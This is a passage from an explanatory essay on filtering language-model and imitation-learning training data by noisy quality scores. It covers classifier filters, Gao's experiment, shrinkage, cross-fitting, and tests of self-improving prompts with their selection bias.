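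For GPT-3, OpenAI extended this judgment to pages that no Reddit user had voted on. According to the survey *Examining User-Friendly and Open-Sourced Large GPT Models* (2023), OpenAI trained a classifier with WebText, Wikipedia and web books as examples of good text, and used it to score the rest of the web.

The classifier largely removes one kind of luck. With a threshold of 3, a stray vote or two can decide whether a page enters WebText, but a classifier learns only features that many of the reference pages share. As Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) explain in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, an ideal classifier ranks a page by how common such pages are in the reference collection, divided by how common they are on the web. Suppose a share *ε* of the reference pages got in by accident and are random draws from the web. Write *g*(*x*) for the frequency of pages like *x* among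 the other reference pages and *b*(*x*) for their frequency on the web. The ratio is then

((1 − *ε*)*g*(*x*) + *εb*(*x*)) / *b*(*x*) = (1 − *ε*) × *g*(*x*)/*b*(*x*) + *ε*

which puts pages in the same order for any *ε* below 1. But any taste that Reddit users share affects the ranking directly. Scoring a page again doesn't reveal this error, because the classifier gives the same page the same score every time.

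### Gao's experiment

*An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021) tested the common belief that stricter filtering always gives better training text. GPT-3's filter had discarded about 98.7 percent of its raw data, but OpenAI hadn't released the data or the classifier, so Gao trained a similar classifier to distinguish OpenWebText2, a public counterpart of WebText, from unfiltered Common Crawl.

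Like GPT-3's filter, Gao's had no fixed cutoff. For each page with a score *s* between 0 and 1, it drew a random number from a Pareto distribution and kept the page if that number exceeded 1 − *s*. If the distribution starts at zero, a page passes with probability (2 − *s*)^(−*α*), so a page with a perfect score always passes. A larger *α* makes the filter stricter.

| *α* | Documents discarded | Chance of passing with a score of 0.5 | Chance of passing with a score of 0 |
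|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 67% | 50% |
| 2 | 64% | 44% | 25% |
| 3 | 76% | 30% | 13% |
| 4 | 83% | 20% | 6% |
| 5 | 88% | 13% | 3% |
| 8 | 93% | 4% | 0.4% |

Gao collected 40 GB of filtered text at each of these six settings. At the strictest setting, Gao had to filter about 8.6 times as many documents as at the loosest to keep the same number. Gao then trained models with 1.3 billion parameters, each for the same number of steps, and tested them on 13 tasks without further training.

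Average accuracy rose and then fell as the filter became stricter. Several tasks showed no clear trend because the models scored near chance or the results varied too much. On most of the others, accuracy also rose and then fell, though it peaked at different levels of filtering. On almost every task, the strictest filter did not produce the best model.

The error bars account only for the limited number of test questions, not for differences between training runs. Using 13 tasks doesn't make up for this, because one unlucky run would lower many of its scores at once. The overall pattern is still informative, but the exact location of the peak is uncertain.

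### Was it regressional Goodhart?

Gao suggested that the decline was due to regressional Goodhart. Every model had 40 GB of text, so a shortage of text can't explain it. But independent, normally distributed noise can't either, because expected quality would then keep rising with the score.

That result holds for Gao's soft filter as well as for a fixed cutoff. Raising *α* from 5 to 8 multiplies each page's chance of passing by (2 − *s*)^(−3), which is larger for higher scores. The kept text therefore shifts toward higher-scoring pages, and if those pages are better on average, its average quality must rise.

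Gao's fuller explanation describes a systematic error. As the filter gets stricter, the remaining documents increasingly share superficial features with the reference collection. A classifier that looks for WebText-like pages would also reject good text of kinds rare in WebText.

To test this, Gao trained a second classifier to distinguish books from OpenWebText and used it to estimate how book-like each filtered collection was. The book-like share stayed roughly level until the quality filter discarded about 60 percent of documents, then fell sharply. The share of text resembling medical abstracts followed a similar pattern but began to fall earlier. If the quality filter simply favored good writing, stricter filtering should have raised the book-like share by removing junk that doesn't resemble books.

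These declines came before declines on related tasks. Book-like text began to fall first, and performance on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a story passage, began to fall after about another 20 percentage points of the data had been discarded. Medical text also fell slightly before the main drop on PubmedQA, a test of answering medical research questions.

This is good evidence of a systematic preference, but the measurement is imperfect. The second classifier was trained only to distinguish books from OpenWebText, but it also scored spam on that scale, so some of the "book-like" text the filter removed may have been junk. Gao also didn't test whether adding books or medical text back to the strictly filtered collection would restore the scores.

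Heavy-tailed noise is another possible explanation, since it can cause a rise and fall even when it is independent of quality. In the earlier example with Cauchy noise, the best filter discarded 62.5 percent of players, which is within Gao's range. *AboutMe* (2024), a study of which web pages common filters remove, found that regression-based classifiers give most Common Crawl pages low scores. This skew doesn't show that the errors are heavy-tailed, since it may only mean that most pages are poor.

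The change in subject matter is evidence against this explanation. If the noise were independent of everything about a page, including its subject, a very strict filter would at worst return the selection to the raw web's mix of subjects, and it would not remove medical text in particular.

Loss of variety is harder to rule out. The theory of filtering compares the average quality of individual demonstrations, but a collection can get worse even if every page in it is excellent. Suppose a model's accuracy on a subject rises by 10 points with each tenfold increase in text about it. If stricter filtering reduces medical text from 10 percent of the collection to 1 percent, accuracy on medical questions falls by 10 points. Accuracy on the other subjects rises by only 0.4 points as their share grows from 90 to 99 percent.

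In Gao's experiment, the loss of variety and the classifier's preference are probably part of the same process, because the preference determines which subjects disappear. This process fits extremal Goodhart better than regressional Goodhart, because resemblance to WebText helps separate ordinary prose from spam at low scores, but at high scores, where most of the spam is gone, it mainly separates one kind of good prose from another.

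### What quality classifiers measure

*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) used a language model to rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia while preserving their information. Three classifiers then rated the educational value of both versions from 0 to 5. The average score rose from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6, depending on the classifier. Between 5 and 7 percent of the documents originally scored 2 or lower but passed a cutoff of 3 after rewriting.

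Because each pair contained the same information, style must explain much of the difference. The automatic rewriting may also have made some pages clearer, and so better for training, and it could have introduced mistakes. Still, one classifier's scores rose in all 26 subject areas the researchers examined with it.

Nait Saada and colleagues found that ranking by a ratio can discard kinds of text that are common in the reference collection. Suppose encyclopedia articles make up 20 percent of the reference collection and 10 percent of the web, while exam questions make up 1 percent and 0.01 percent. The ratio is 2 for encyclopedia articles and 100 for exam questions, so a strict enough filter will keep the exam questions and discard the articles, even though the reference collection contains 20 times as many articles.

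They tested this with models of 350 million parameters and enough text that none had to be repeated at any setting. Stricter filtering generally improved accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, although the strictest filters did worse when the reference collection was mathematical web pages. But for most reference collections, as filtering became stricter, the models first got better at predicting the reference text and then got worse. In two cases, strict filtering made these predictions worse than no filtering.

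The researchers then divided one reference collection into ten parts by classifier score. Models trained on more strictly filtered text were better at predicting the highest-scoring part and much worse at predicting the lowest-scoring part. The filter selected text that resembled the most distinctive part of the reference collection rather than the collection as a whole.

Nait Saada and colleagues built a reference collection large enough to train on, then used it to filter the web again. A model trained on the top 1 percent from the second filter reached 53.8 percent accuracy, compared with 50.1 percent for a model trained directly on the reference collection. They conclude that filters work mainly by removing bad text, and they advise against trying to isolate a small "golden" set.

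The classifiers can also make strange mistakes at both ends of the scale. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined a classifier trained in the same way as a widely used one from the DataComp-LM project. Its top-ranked page was a short item about a fashion label that had set aside $10,000 for medical supplies, while it gave many informative, well-written pages a 0 percent chance of being high quality. These are selected cases, so they don't show how common such errors are.

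### The choice of reference collection

DataComp-LM is a public benchmark for comparing ways of choosing pretraining text. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained the benchmark's classifier on good examples from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers, and from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit community where people ask for simple explanations. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), the project chose the ELI5 answers with the most karma, so Reddit votes again helped to define quality.

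Li and colleagues compared three fractions of the text to keep and four reference collections, using models with about 7 billion parameters. CORE averages scores on 22 tasks, with random guessing scoring 0 and perfect answers scoring 100. MMLU is a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25.

| Reference collection | Retained fraction | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and ELI5 | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2 |
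| OpenHermes and ELI5 | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2 |
| OpenHermes and ELI5 | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| OpenWebText2 | 10% | 34.7 | 25.0 |

The strictest filter tested gave the best results on both measures, but this doesn't contradict Gao's finding. The comparison stopped at 10 percent, so it couldn't show whether an even stricter filter would have made the results worse. It also began with text that had already passed several cleaning rules.

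Changing the reference collection affected CORE scores more than changing the threshold did, but the two changes affected MMLU scores about equally. OpenWebText2, which Gao used, did worst on CORE. A model of the same size trained on RefinedWeb, a dataset cleaned by rules without a quality classifier, scored 36.9, so filtering for resemblance to OpenWebText2 may have been worse than using no classifier. The comparison is indirect because Li and colleagues applied their classifiers to their own reproduction of RefinedWeb, not the published dataset.

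The success of OpenHermes and ELI5 may partly reflect the choice of benchmarks. Both collections consist largely of questions or instructions with answers, as do many benchmarks, so a filter that favors this format could raise benchmark scores more than it improves the model's general ability. Because a benchmark is a proxy, the best filter for it may not be the best for other uses.

Li and colleagues also found that more variety does not always help. When they replaced a third of the filtered web text with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, Stack Exchange answers and code, the CORE score of a smaller model fell from 31.1 to 29.9. The same additions raised the score from 23.7 to 25.9 when the web text came from C4, an older dataset with weaker filtering.

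*FLUX* (2026) tried five combinations of cutoffs for two classifiers. Keeping 26.9 percent of the text gave the best average score, 50.65 percent. A slightly stricter combination scored 50.28 percent, and the loosest, which kept 33.3 percent of the text, scored 50.12 percent. These gaps are small and could easily be due to chance in training.

### When the filtered text runs out

Even with a perfect quality score, a filter can be too strict if it leaves so little text that the model has to train on it too many times. Goyal, Maini and colleagues studied this in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) with CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. They started with 128 million image-caption pairs, and one filter kept the 10 percent that an existing model rated as the closest matches.

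With 128 million training examples, counting repetitions, the filtered data raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 percentage points over unfiltered data. Beyond about 450 million examples, the unfiltered data did better. By then, training had used each filtered pair about 35 times but each unfiltered pair only 3 or 4 times.

Goyal and colleagues assume that the value of an example decays exponentially with repetition. They describe a model's error after *n* examples as *y* = *an*^*b* + *d*, where *b* is negative and a more negative *b* means more useful data. After *k* repetitions, *b* shrinks to

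*b* × (1/2)^(*k*/*τ*)

where *τ* is the number of repetitions that halves it. Good data start with a more negative *b*, but a strict filter makes *k* grow faster. The best retained fraction therefore rises with the amount of training. In their experiments, keeping the top 10 to 20 percent worked best with 32 million training examples, while keeping 40 percent did better with 640 million.

This is the trade-off between selection and sample size, but a small dataset also becomes less useful as the training budget grows. The decline Gao found must have a different cause, because every filter in that experiment supplied the same amount of text. The numbers for image-caption models may not apply to language models, which usually train on each page far fewer times.

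Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether language models would eventually do best with no filter. They drew a random sample of 670 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from Common Crawl, then applied five filters to it:

| Filter | Text retained |
|---|---|
| Common English words required | 50.4% |
| Repetitive pages removed | 45.3% |
| English pages only | 28.2% |
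| All of RefinedWeb's cleaning rules | 13% |
| DataComp-LM's full filter | 2.1% |

They trained models of different sizes for different lengths of time, repeating the text as necessary. Their main measure was prediction loss, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability a model assigned to the actual next token, so lower is better. They averaged the loss over three collections, one each of ordinary cleaned web pages, educational web pages and synthetic text.

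Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually reached a lower loss when trained on the unfiltered text than when trained on the output of any of the five filters. The lowest loss, from a model with a billion parameters trained on the unfiltered sample, was 3.37, which is equivalent to choosing among about 29 equally likely tokens. For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, the unfiltered text didn't overtake the four looser filters and showed no sign of doing so.

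With little computing power, the unfiltered text was the worst choice. It gave the best results only after long training, when models had already gone through the smaller filtered collections many times. So the discarded text still contains something useful, but this result doesn't show that it is as useful per page as the text that passed. DataComp-LM's filter left only about 14 million tokens, so Mohri and colleagues also tried 100 million tokens selected with the same filter. The unfiltered sample still did better with large enough models and enough training.

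With larger collections, unfiltered text needs much more training to outperform filtered text. For a model with a billion parameters, unfiltered text outperformed text filtered with RefinedWeb's method after about one pass through a sample of 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion, and ten passes through 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes. From these trends, Mohri and colleagues estimate that the full collection of 240 trillion tokens would outperform its RefinedWeb version after about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations of training, about 2,000 times their figure of 5 × 10²⁶ for the largest current pretraining runs.

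The estimate is very uncertain. It extends results from at most 10 billion tokens to a collection 24,000 times as large, and some of the data points it uses are projections from unfinished training. The two methods of extrapolation agree, but both use the same experiments. Those experiments compare unfiltered text only with RefinedWeb, so the estimate doesn't cover when unfiltered text would beat a better filter. The full web also contains more duplicates than a small sample, and the experiments didn't include the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

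### Predicting text and acting well

Filtering can improve a policy even when training on unfiltered data would predict the demonstrators' behavior more accurately. Most of the thousand video-game players waded across the river, which was the worse route, so a clone that predicted them perfectly would usually wade too.

A language model can often avoid this problem because the preceding text shows what kind of page it is continuing. Mohri and colleagues demonstrated this by adding documents with their words in random order to the training data. Large models eventually used the extra text to improve their predictions of normal text. The advantage disappeared at the first word of a document, where a model cannot tell whether the rest is scrambled.

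A behavioral clone has the same difficulty when the situation doesn't reveal how skilled the demonstrator was. This may be why recordings from inexperienced operators helped the robot network with a short memory but harmed the simpler one.

Mohri and colleagues expect wrong answers to do more harm than unusual kinds of text. In their theoretical model, a learner gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the similar examples in the training data. Let *q* be the share of those examples with the right answer, *t* the fraction of right examples that pass the filter, and *f* the fraction of wrong examples that pass. Filtering then lowers the loss on the right answer by

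−log(*q* + (1 − *q*) × *f*/*t*)

The improvement is positive if right examples are more likely to pass the filter than wrong ones. In the video game, *q* is 0.3. The filter for the top hundred players keeps 60 of the 300 who used the bridge and 40 of the 700 who waded, so *t* is 0.2 and *f* is 0.057. The improvement is −log(0.5), or 0.69, because the probability of using the bridge doubles from 0.3 to 0.6.

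If 99 percent of the examples were already right, even a perfect filter could improve the loss by only 0.01. Mohri and colleagues argue that factual text on the web is closer to this case. They searched for documents related to test questions in four subjects and had a language model judge them. In every subject, documents supporting the correct answer outnumbered those contradicting it by more than ten to one on average. The check was small and keyword-based, and most of the documents neither supported nor contradicted the answer. In a collection of demonstrations, by contrast, most players may choose the worse action.

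The formula also shows how a strict filter can do harm. If the filter removes nearly all the right examples for some situation, *t* approaches zero, and the result gets worse unless *f* shrinks at least as fast. For example, a filter that favors calm river crossings could remove nearly all the examples of recovering from a strong current.

Average prediction loss can hide such failures because it gives every prediction equal weight. If a game has 1,000 moves and one river crossing, reducing the loss at the crossing by 0.69 lowers the average by only about 0.0007, even though the choice of route may decide the final score.

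## Can the luck be removed before training?

A laboratory can remove only part of the luck before training. It can usually use the scores it already has to estimate how much luck its selected demonstrations had on average. To find out which demonstrations were lucky, it needs more information, such as the number of ratings behind each score, a new rating, or, in a card game, a record of the cards each player drew. None of these methods removes an error that every rater shares.

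### Shrinking the scores

Kelley's correction toward the mean now usually goes by the name *shrinkage*. Suppose a collection of answers has an average quality of 6 on a ten-point scale, true quality has a variance of 1, and the error in a single rating has a variance of 4. An average of *n* independent ratings then has a reliability of 1/(1 + 4/*n*), which equals *n*/(*n* + 4), and the shrunken estimate is

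6 + (*n*/(*n* + 4)) × (average rating − 6)

The answer would have this average if it had received four extra ratings of 6.

If two answers have average ratings of 9 and 8, and each has four ratings, the reliability is 0.5 for both and the estimates are 7.5 and 7. These are more realistic than the raw averages, but a filter would choose the first answer either way. If the first answer has two ratings and the second has 20, their reliabilities are 0.33 and 0.83. The estimates become 7 and 7.67, and the second answer moves ahead.

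Shrinkage can therefore improve the selection itself when some scores are much noisier than others. In the earlier example with the random jackpot, the top 1 percent of games by raw score had an average skill of 0.29. If the laboratory records which version each game came from and shrinks each score by the right amount, the average skill of the top 1 percent rises to 2.37, because almost no jackpot games are selected.

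Shrinkage helps less when scores are more reliable. *Shrink Responsibly* (Hull and Kolesár, 2026) estimated how much each grade in the elementary and middle schools of a North Carolina district raised its pupils' test scores. The estimates had a standard deviation of 0.121 and an average standard error of 0.052 in elementary schools, compared with 0.153 and 0.035 in middle schools. These figures imply reliabilities of roughly 0.82 and 0.95, so shrinkage has more to correct in elementary schools.

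The usual formula shrinks every score toward the same mean, which assumes that how noisy a score is has no relation to true quality. Hull and Kolesár point out that this assumption fails if better schools attract more students and so have more precise estimates. According to *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters* (2022), choices based on shrunken scores can then be worse than choices based on raw ones.

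Ratings on a public site could easily violate the assumption. Suppose a tenth of the answers come from specialists on obscure subjects and average 8 in quality, while the rest average 6. A specialist's answer with two ratings averages 8, and a popular answer with 20 ratings averages 7.5. Shrinking both toward the overall mean of 6.2 gives 6.9 and 7.3, which puts the popular answer ahead. Shrinking each toward its own group's mean gives 8 and 7.25, which puts the specialist's answer ahead, and this ranking is better if the laboratory has identified the groups correctly.

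Ranking by the shrunken estimate also favors answers with many ratings, as *Making the cut* (2013) found for this kind of ranking in general. Whether that is a fault depends on the goal. The answer with two ratings averaging 9 has an estimated quality of 7.0, and one with 20 ratings averaging 7.3 has an estimated quality of 7.1. But the first has an 11 percent chance of a true quality above 8, compared with 1 percent for the second. A laboratory should choose the second if it wants the highest average quality, and the first if it wants as many outstanding answers as possible. For the latter goal, *Invidious Comparisons* (2020) recommends ranking by the probability of belonging to the top group when precision varies.

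If the goal is high average quality, the estimates don't need to be very accurate. *Empirical Bayes Selection for Value Maximization* (2022) proves that the value lost through wrong choices shrinks faster than the errors in the estimates. Most wrong choices involve items close to the threshold, where swapping one for another loses little value.

### A second score for the finalists

When all scores are equally noisy, the laboratory needs new scores to improve the ranking. It can save money by rescoring only the demonstrations with a realistic chance of passing the filter.

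Suppose again that skill and noise each have a standard deviation of 1, and that the laboratory wants to keep 100 of its 1,000 games. The table compares several plans. Where a game has two scores, the final choice uses their average.

| Plan | Scores needed | Average skill of the 100 kept |
|---|---|---|
| Score 500 games twice | 1,000 | 1.14 |
| Score 1,000 games once | 1,000 | 1.24 |
| Score 800 games once, then the best 200 again | 1,000 | 1.32 |
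| Score 1,000 games once, then the best 200 again | 1,200 | 1.40 |
| Score 1,000 games twice | 2,000 | 1.43 |

With a budget of 1,000 scores, the laboratory does better to leave 200 games unscored and use those scores to score the finalists a second time. With 200 more scores, it can score every game once and the finalists twice. This gives about 85 percent of the benefit of scoring every game twice, with a fifth of the extra scoring.

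A second score overstates the winners' skill if it is also used to choose them. In the fourth plan, the two scores of the final hundred average 2.11 above the mean, but their skill averages only 1.40. An unbiased estimate requires a third score that isn't used in the selection.

Researchers in evolutionary robotics face the same problem. *Quality-diversity* algorithms build a collection of good but different solutions, such as many ways for a robot to walk, by keeping the best-scoring solution of each kind. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023) explains that if the algorithm tests each solution only once, most of the final collection can be lucky solutions that perform worse than their scores suggest. For example, a sensor glitch might make a slow walker look like the fastest.

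One remedy is to test every solution many times, perhaps 100. *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020) describes adaptive sampling, which needs fewer tests because it repeats them only on promising candidates. It works well when only the quality score is noisy, and less well when noise also affects which kind of solution a candidate seems to be. According to *Extract-QD Framework* (2025), it also has to run its tests one after another, so it is slow on hardware built for many simultaneous tests.

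These algorithms can run the same controller again. A laboratory can also show a written answer to new raters, but it can't repeat a human player's game with new cards. The player would have to play again, perhaps better or worse, which would produce a new demonstration rather than a second score for the old one.

### Subtracting luck that the recording reveals

Sometimes the recording is enough to remove luck without a replay. *AIVAT* (2016) introduced a method for games such as poker. After each chance event, like a deal of cards, it estimates how good the player's position is, subtracts the average estimate over all possible deals, and takes the difference off the final score. If the player's cards are worth 9 points and an average deal is worth 2, the correction takes off 7 points.

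The correction averages zero over all possible deals, so poor estimates of the positions leave more noise in the score but don't bias it. In a test on a real game, the method cut the standard deviation of the results to a third, so researchers needed about a tenth as much data to reach the same conclusion. If a laboratory could cut the noise in the worked example by the same factor, reliability would rise from 0.5 to 0.9.

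This kind of correction also changes which behavior a clone copies. In the video game with the gamble, a winning gamble scores 30 points, but 24 of those come from the chance event. The corrected score is 6, below the safe route's 10, so a filter would keep the safe games. ESPER has a similar effect because it averages over episodes with similar behavior.

The method requires known probabilities for the chance events, which are available for a card game but not for a kitchen robot. It also uses knowledge of the players' strategies, which researchers have for programs but not for people, so it would probably reduce noise less for human play. According to *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026), its main uses so far include evaluations of the poker programs DeepStack and Pluribus. Those evaluations measured how well a program played on average,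 which is easier than ranking single games.

### Choosing on one half and checking on the other

A laboratory that has several ratings for each answer can choose answers using half of each answer's ratings and check the choice with the other half. This gives it a fresh score without buying more ratings.

Suppose every answer in the worked example has four ratings. If the laboratory uses two of them to select the top 10 percent, the selected answers average 2.15 above the mean on those two ratings and about 1.43 on the other two. The lower figure is an unbiased estimate of the selected answers' average skill.

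Splitting the ratings weakens the selection, since the top 10 percent would have an average skill of 1.57 with all four ratings instead of 1.43. The laboratory can avoid this loss by choosing its training data with all four ratings and using the split only for its report. For the report, it selects on the first half of the ratings and checks on the second, then swaps the halves and averages the two results, a procedure called *cross-fitting*. The reported figure of 1.43 would be somewhat too low for the training set, but the raw average would be off by much more.

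Simulations in *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) support using different methods to choose a treatment and to estimate how good it is. In each simulated experiment, a company compares two treatments on 20 to 100 people and adopts the one with the better result. Simply comparing the two treatments' averages over all the data was the best way to choose. Cross-fitting gave the least biased estimate of how good the chosen treatment was when the two were equally good or nearly so. When they differed greatly, the uncorrected average was good enough, because luck rarely decided the winner.

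Splitting works because the errors in the two halves are independent. It fails if the laboratory trains a model on each half and uses the second model to check the first one's choices, since both models may make the same mistakes. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, demonstrated this with simulated data on matching refugees to cities, in which no matching could raise employment above the level of random assignment. The standard method, which uses a model to predict the results of untried assignments, still showed gains of about 60 percent. Published studies of refugee matching had reported gains of 22 to 75 percent.

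The simulation doesn't prove that the published gains were false, and one of the groups has since estimated its gains with a method that doesn't rely on such a model. But of 55 papers in *Management Science* that reported improvements from data-driven decisions, 53 used model-based evaluation. A laboratory takes the same risk when it checks one reward model's choices with a second model, if the raters behind both prefer long answers.

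In their earlier paper on policy optimization, Bastani and colleagues try to improve the choice of policy as well as the estimate. Their method looks for policies that are likely to show a significant improvement on held-out data, and gives up some expected performance to do so. These policies stay closer to the one that collected the data, so more of the held-out cases are relevant to them. The method requires the probability of each recorded action. Experimenters know these probabilities if they assigned treatments at random, but nobody knows them for a human demonstrator.

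### Ranking people and weighting recordings

A demonstrator's average score over many games depends less on luck than the score from any single game, but calculating it requires a score for each game. In *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) train a policy and estimate each demonstrator's skill at the same time, without using scores. The skill estimate can vary with the situation, so a player who crosses rivers well but fights badly can influence the policy mainly at river crossings. The method outperformed its competitors in 21 of 23 settings, including robot control and chess, with an average improvement of 7 percent.

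This method doesn't use outcomes, so lucky results can't distort its estimates. It infers skill from actions alone, though, so it could presumably rate a bad habit as skill if most demonstrators share it. It may also need many demonstrators. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) tested a related method with two to eight simulated low-skill demonstrators, and the estimates of their expertise were worse with fewer demonstrators.

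Another option is to keep every recording but give better ones more weight. Hong, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting*, weight an episode with return *G* in proportion to

e^(*G*/*α*)

after rescaling returns to lie between 0 and 1. A smaller *α* concentrates the weight on the best episodes. To avoid rewarding players who merely began in an easy position, a second version replaces *G* with the return minus the average return expected from that starting position. Across 62 benchmark datasets, both versions clearly helped in mixed collections where good episodes were rare, and did about as well as equal weighting elsewhere.

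Weighting doesn't remove luck in what happens after the start, and the method's guarantee holds only for tasks without such luck. With a large collection, the clone takes each action in proportion to its frequency times its average weight. If the weight rises linearly with the return, luck averages out, which is why the proportional rule Russo described favored the safe route in the video game. An exponential weight rises more steeply at higher returns, so a few big wins can outweigh many losses. With *α* = 0.1, a clone of that game's data would gamble 99 percent of the time.

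Weighting does not change the balance of skill and luck either when both are normal and independent. In the worked example, half of the lead in the weighted average score is luck, as with a hard cut. The methods differ in how much data they leave. A hard cut at 10 percent leaves 100 games with an average skill of 1.24. Exponential weights that reach the same average skill concentrate so heavily on a few games that the thousand recordings are equivalent to only about 46 equally weighted ones. With weights that are zero up to a threshold and then rise in a straight line, the equivalent is about 127 at the same average skill. A gentle ramp is slightly better than a hard cut here, and a steep exponential is much worse.

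### A test on self-improving prompts

Hu and Tang provide the most thorough recent test of such corrections, though they selected prompts rather than demonstrations. A language model repeatedly rewrote its own instruction for a task, such as classifying questions or solving arithmetic problems. Each round, it wrote four new versions, and the system kept the best one if it scored higher than the current instruction on a small set of test items. Hu and Tang measured true performance on 600 other items.

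In the main study, whose design was fixed in advance, the final score exceeded accuracy on the 600 items by 13 to 20 points when the system selected on 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it selected on 256. Selecting on more items also led to better instructions for classifying questions, but not for arithmetic. In question classification, the smaller model's true gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points.

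In separate runs, Hu and Tang calculated how much of the winner's lead over the other new versions was real. With 16 items in the selection set, the real share ranged from 1 to 51 percent, depending on the model and task. The theory of selection under noise predicted this share well for sets of 8 to 256 items. Its predictions were off by an average of 3 percentage points when it used the actual distribution of true effects, and by 6 points when it assumed a normal distribution.

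Knowing the size of the error didn't lead to better instructions, however. A shrinkage rule, with settings from pilot runs, accepted a new version only if its estimated true gain was positive. A select-then-confirm rule chose a version on half of the items and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. With 16 items, the shrinkage rule finished 2.1 points below simple acceptance (standard error 1.1), and select-then-confirm finished 1.6 points below (standard error 1.2). These differences could be due to chance, but neither rule showed any sign of a benefit.

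Both rules helped in tests of single decisions on fresh items. Simple acceptance with 16 items lowered true accuracy by an average of 0.47 points per decision, and the shrinkage rule did 0.77 points better. The shrinkage rule helped by accepting fewer new versions, in 8 percent of decisions compared with 44 percent for simple acceptance. The share of accepted versions that were harmful was nearly the same for each, 59 and 58 percent.

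Reusing the same items may explain why this advantage disappeared over whole runs. An instruction that won partly by luck keeps its inflated score, and later versions have to beat that score, which makes simple acceptance stricter even without a correction. Hu and Tang suggested this mechanism but didn't isolate it.

Filtering a fixed collection once is closer to the single decisions, so the disappointing result over whole runs is weak evidence about it. But the shrinkage rule's main advantage was that it could respond to noise by keeping nothing, and a filter that must keep 10 percent can't do that. The whole runs are more relevant to a laboratory that tries many filters and compares the resulting models on the same small validation set.

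Hu and Tang also compared ways of estimating how much an instruction had really improved. The table covers 151 runs that selected on 16 items, in which the true gain averaged 6.2 points.

| Estimate of the gain | Extra evaluations | Average error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the selection items | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| The same score after shrinkage | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| Fresh score on 64 new items | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |

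Shrinkage removed nearly all of the average error without requiring new items, but it corrected too much on some tasks and too little on others. The fresh score was about twice as accurate for any one run, but its typical error was still almost as large as the average gain. A study of small improvements would therefore need several hundred new items.

### What a study of filtering should report

A study should first report the reliability of its scores, estimated by independently scoring each answer in a random sample of the whole collection twice. Without this figure, readers can't tell whether a filter failed to help because the scores were noisy or because there was too little data. If some answers have more ratings than others, the study should report reliability separately for answers with few and many ratings.

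It should also state the fractions of demonstrations and training steps retained, and compare the filtered model with one trained on a random subset with the same number of steps. Each model should be trained several times, because the result of a single run can also be due to luck.

Finally, it should report a fresh score for the retained set, from raters or episodes that played no part in the selection. Rescoring a sample can be enough. In the worked example, rescoring a random 50 of the top hundred games would estimate their average skill with a standard error of less than 0.2, which is precise enough to show that about half of their lead was luck.
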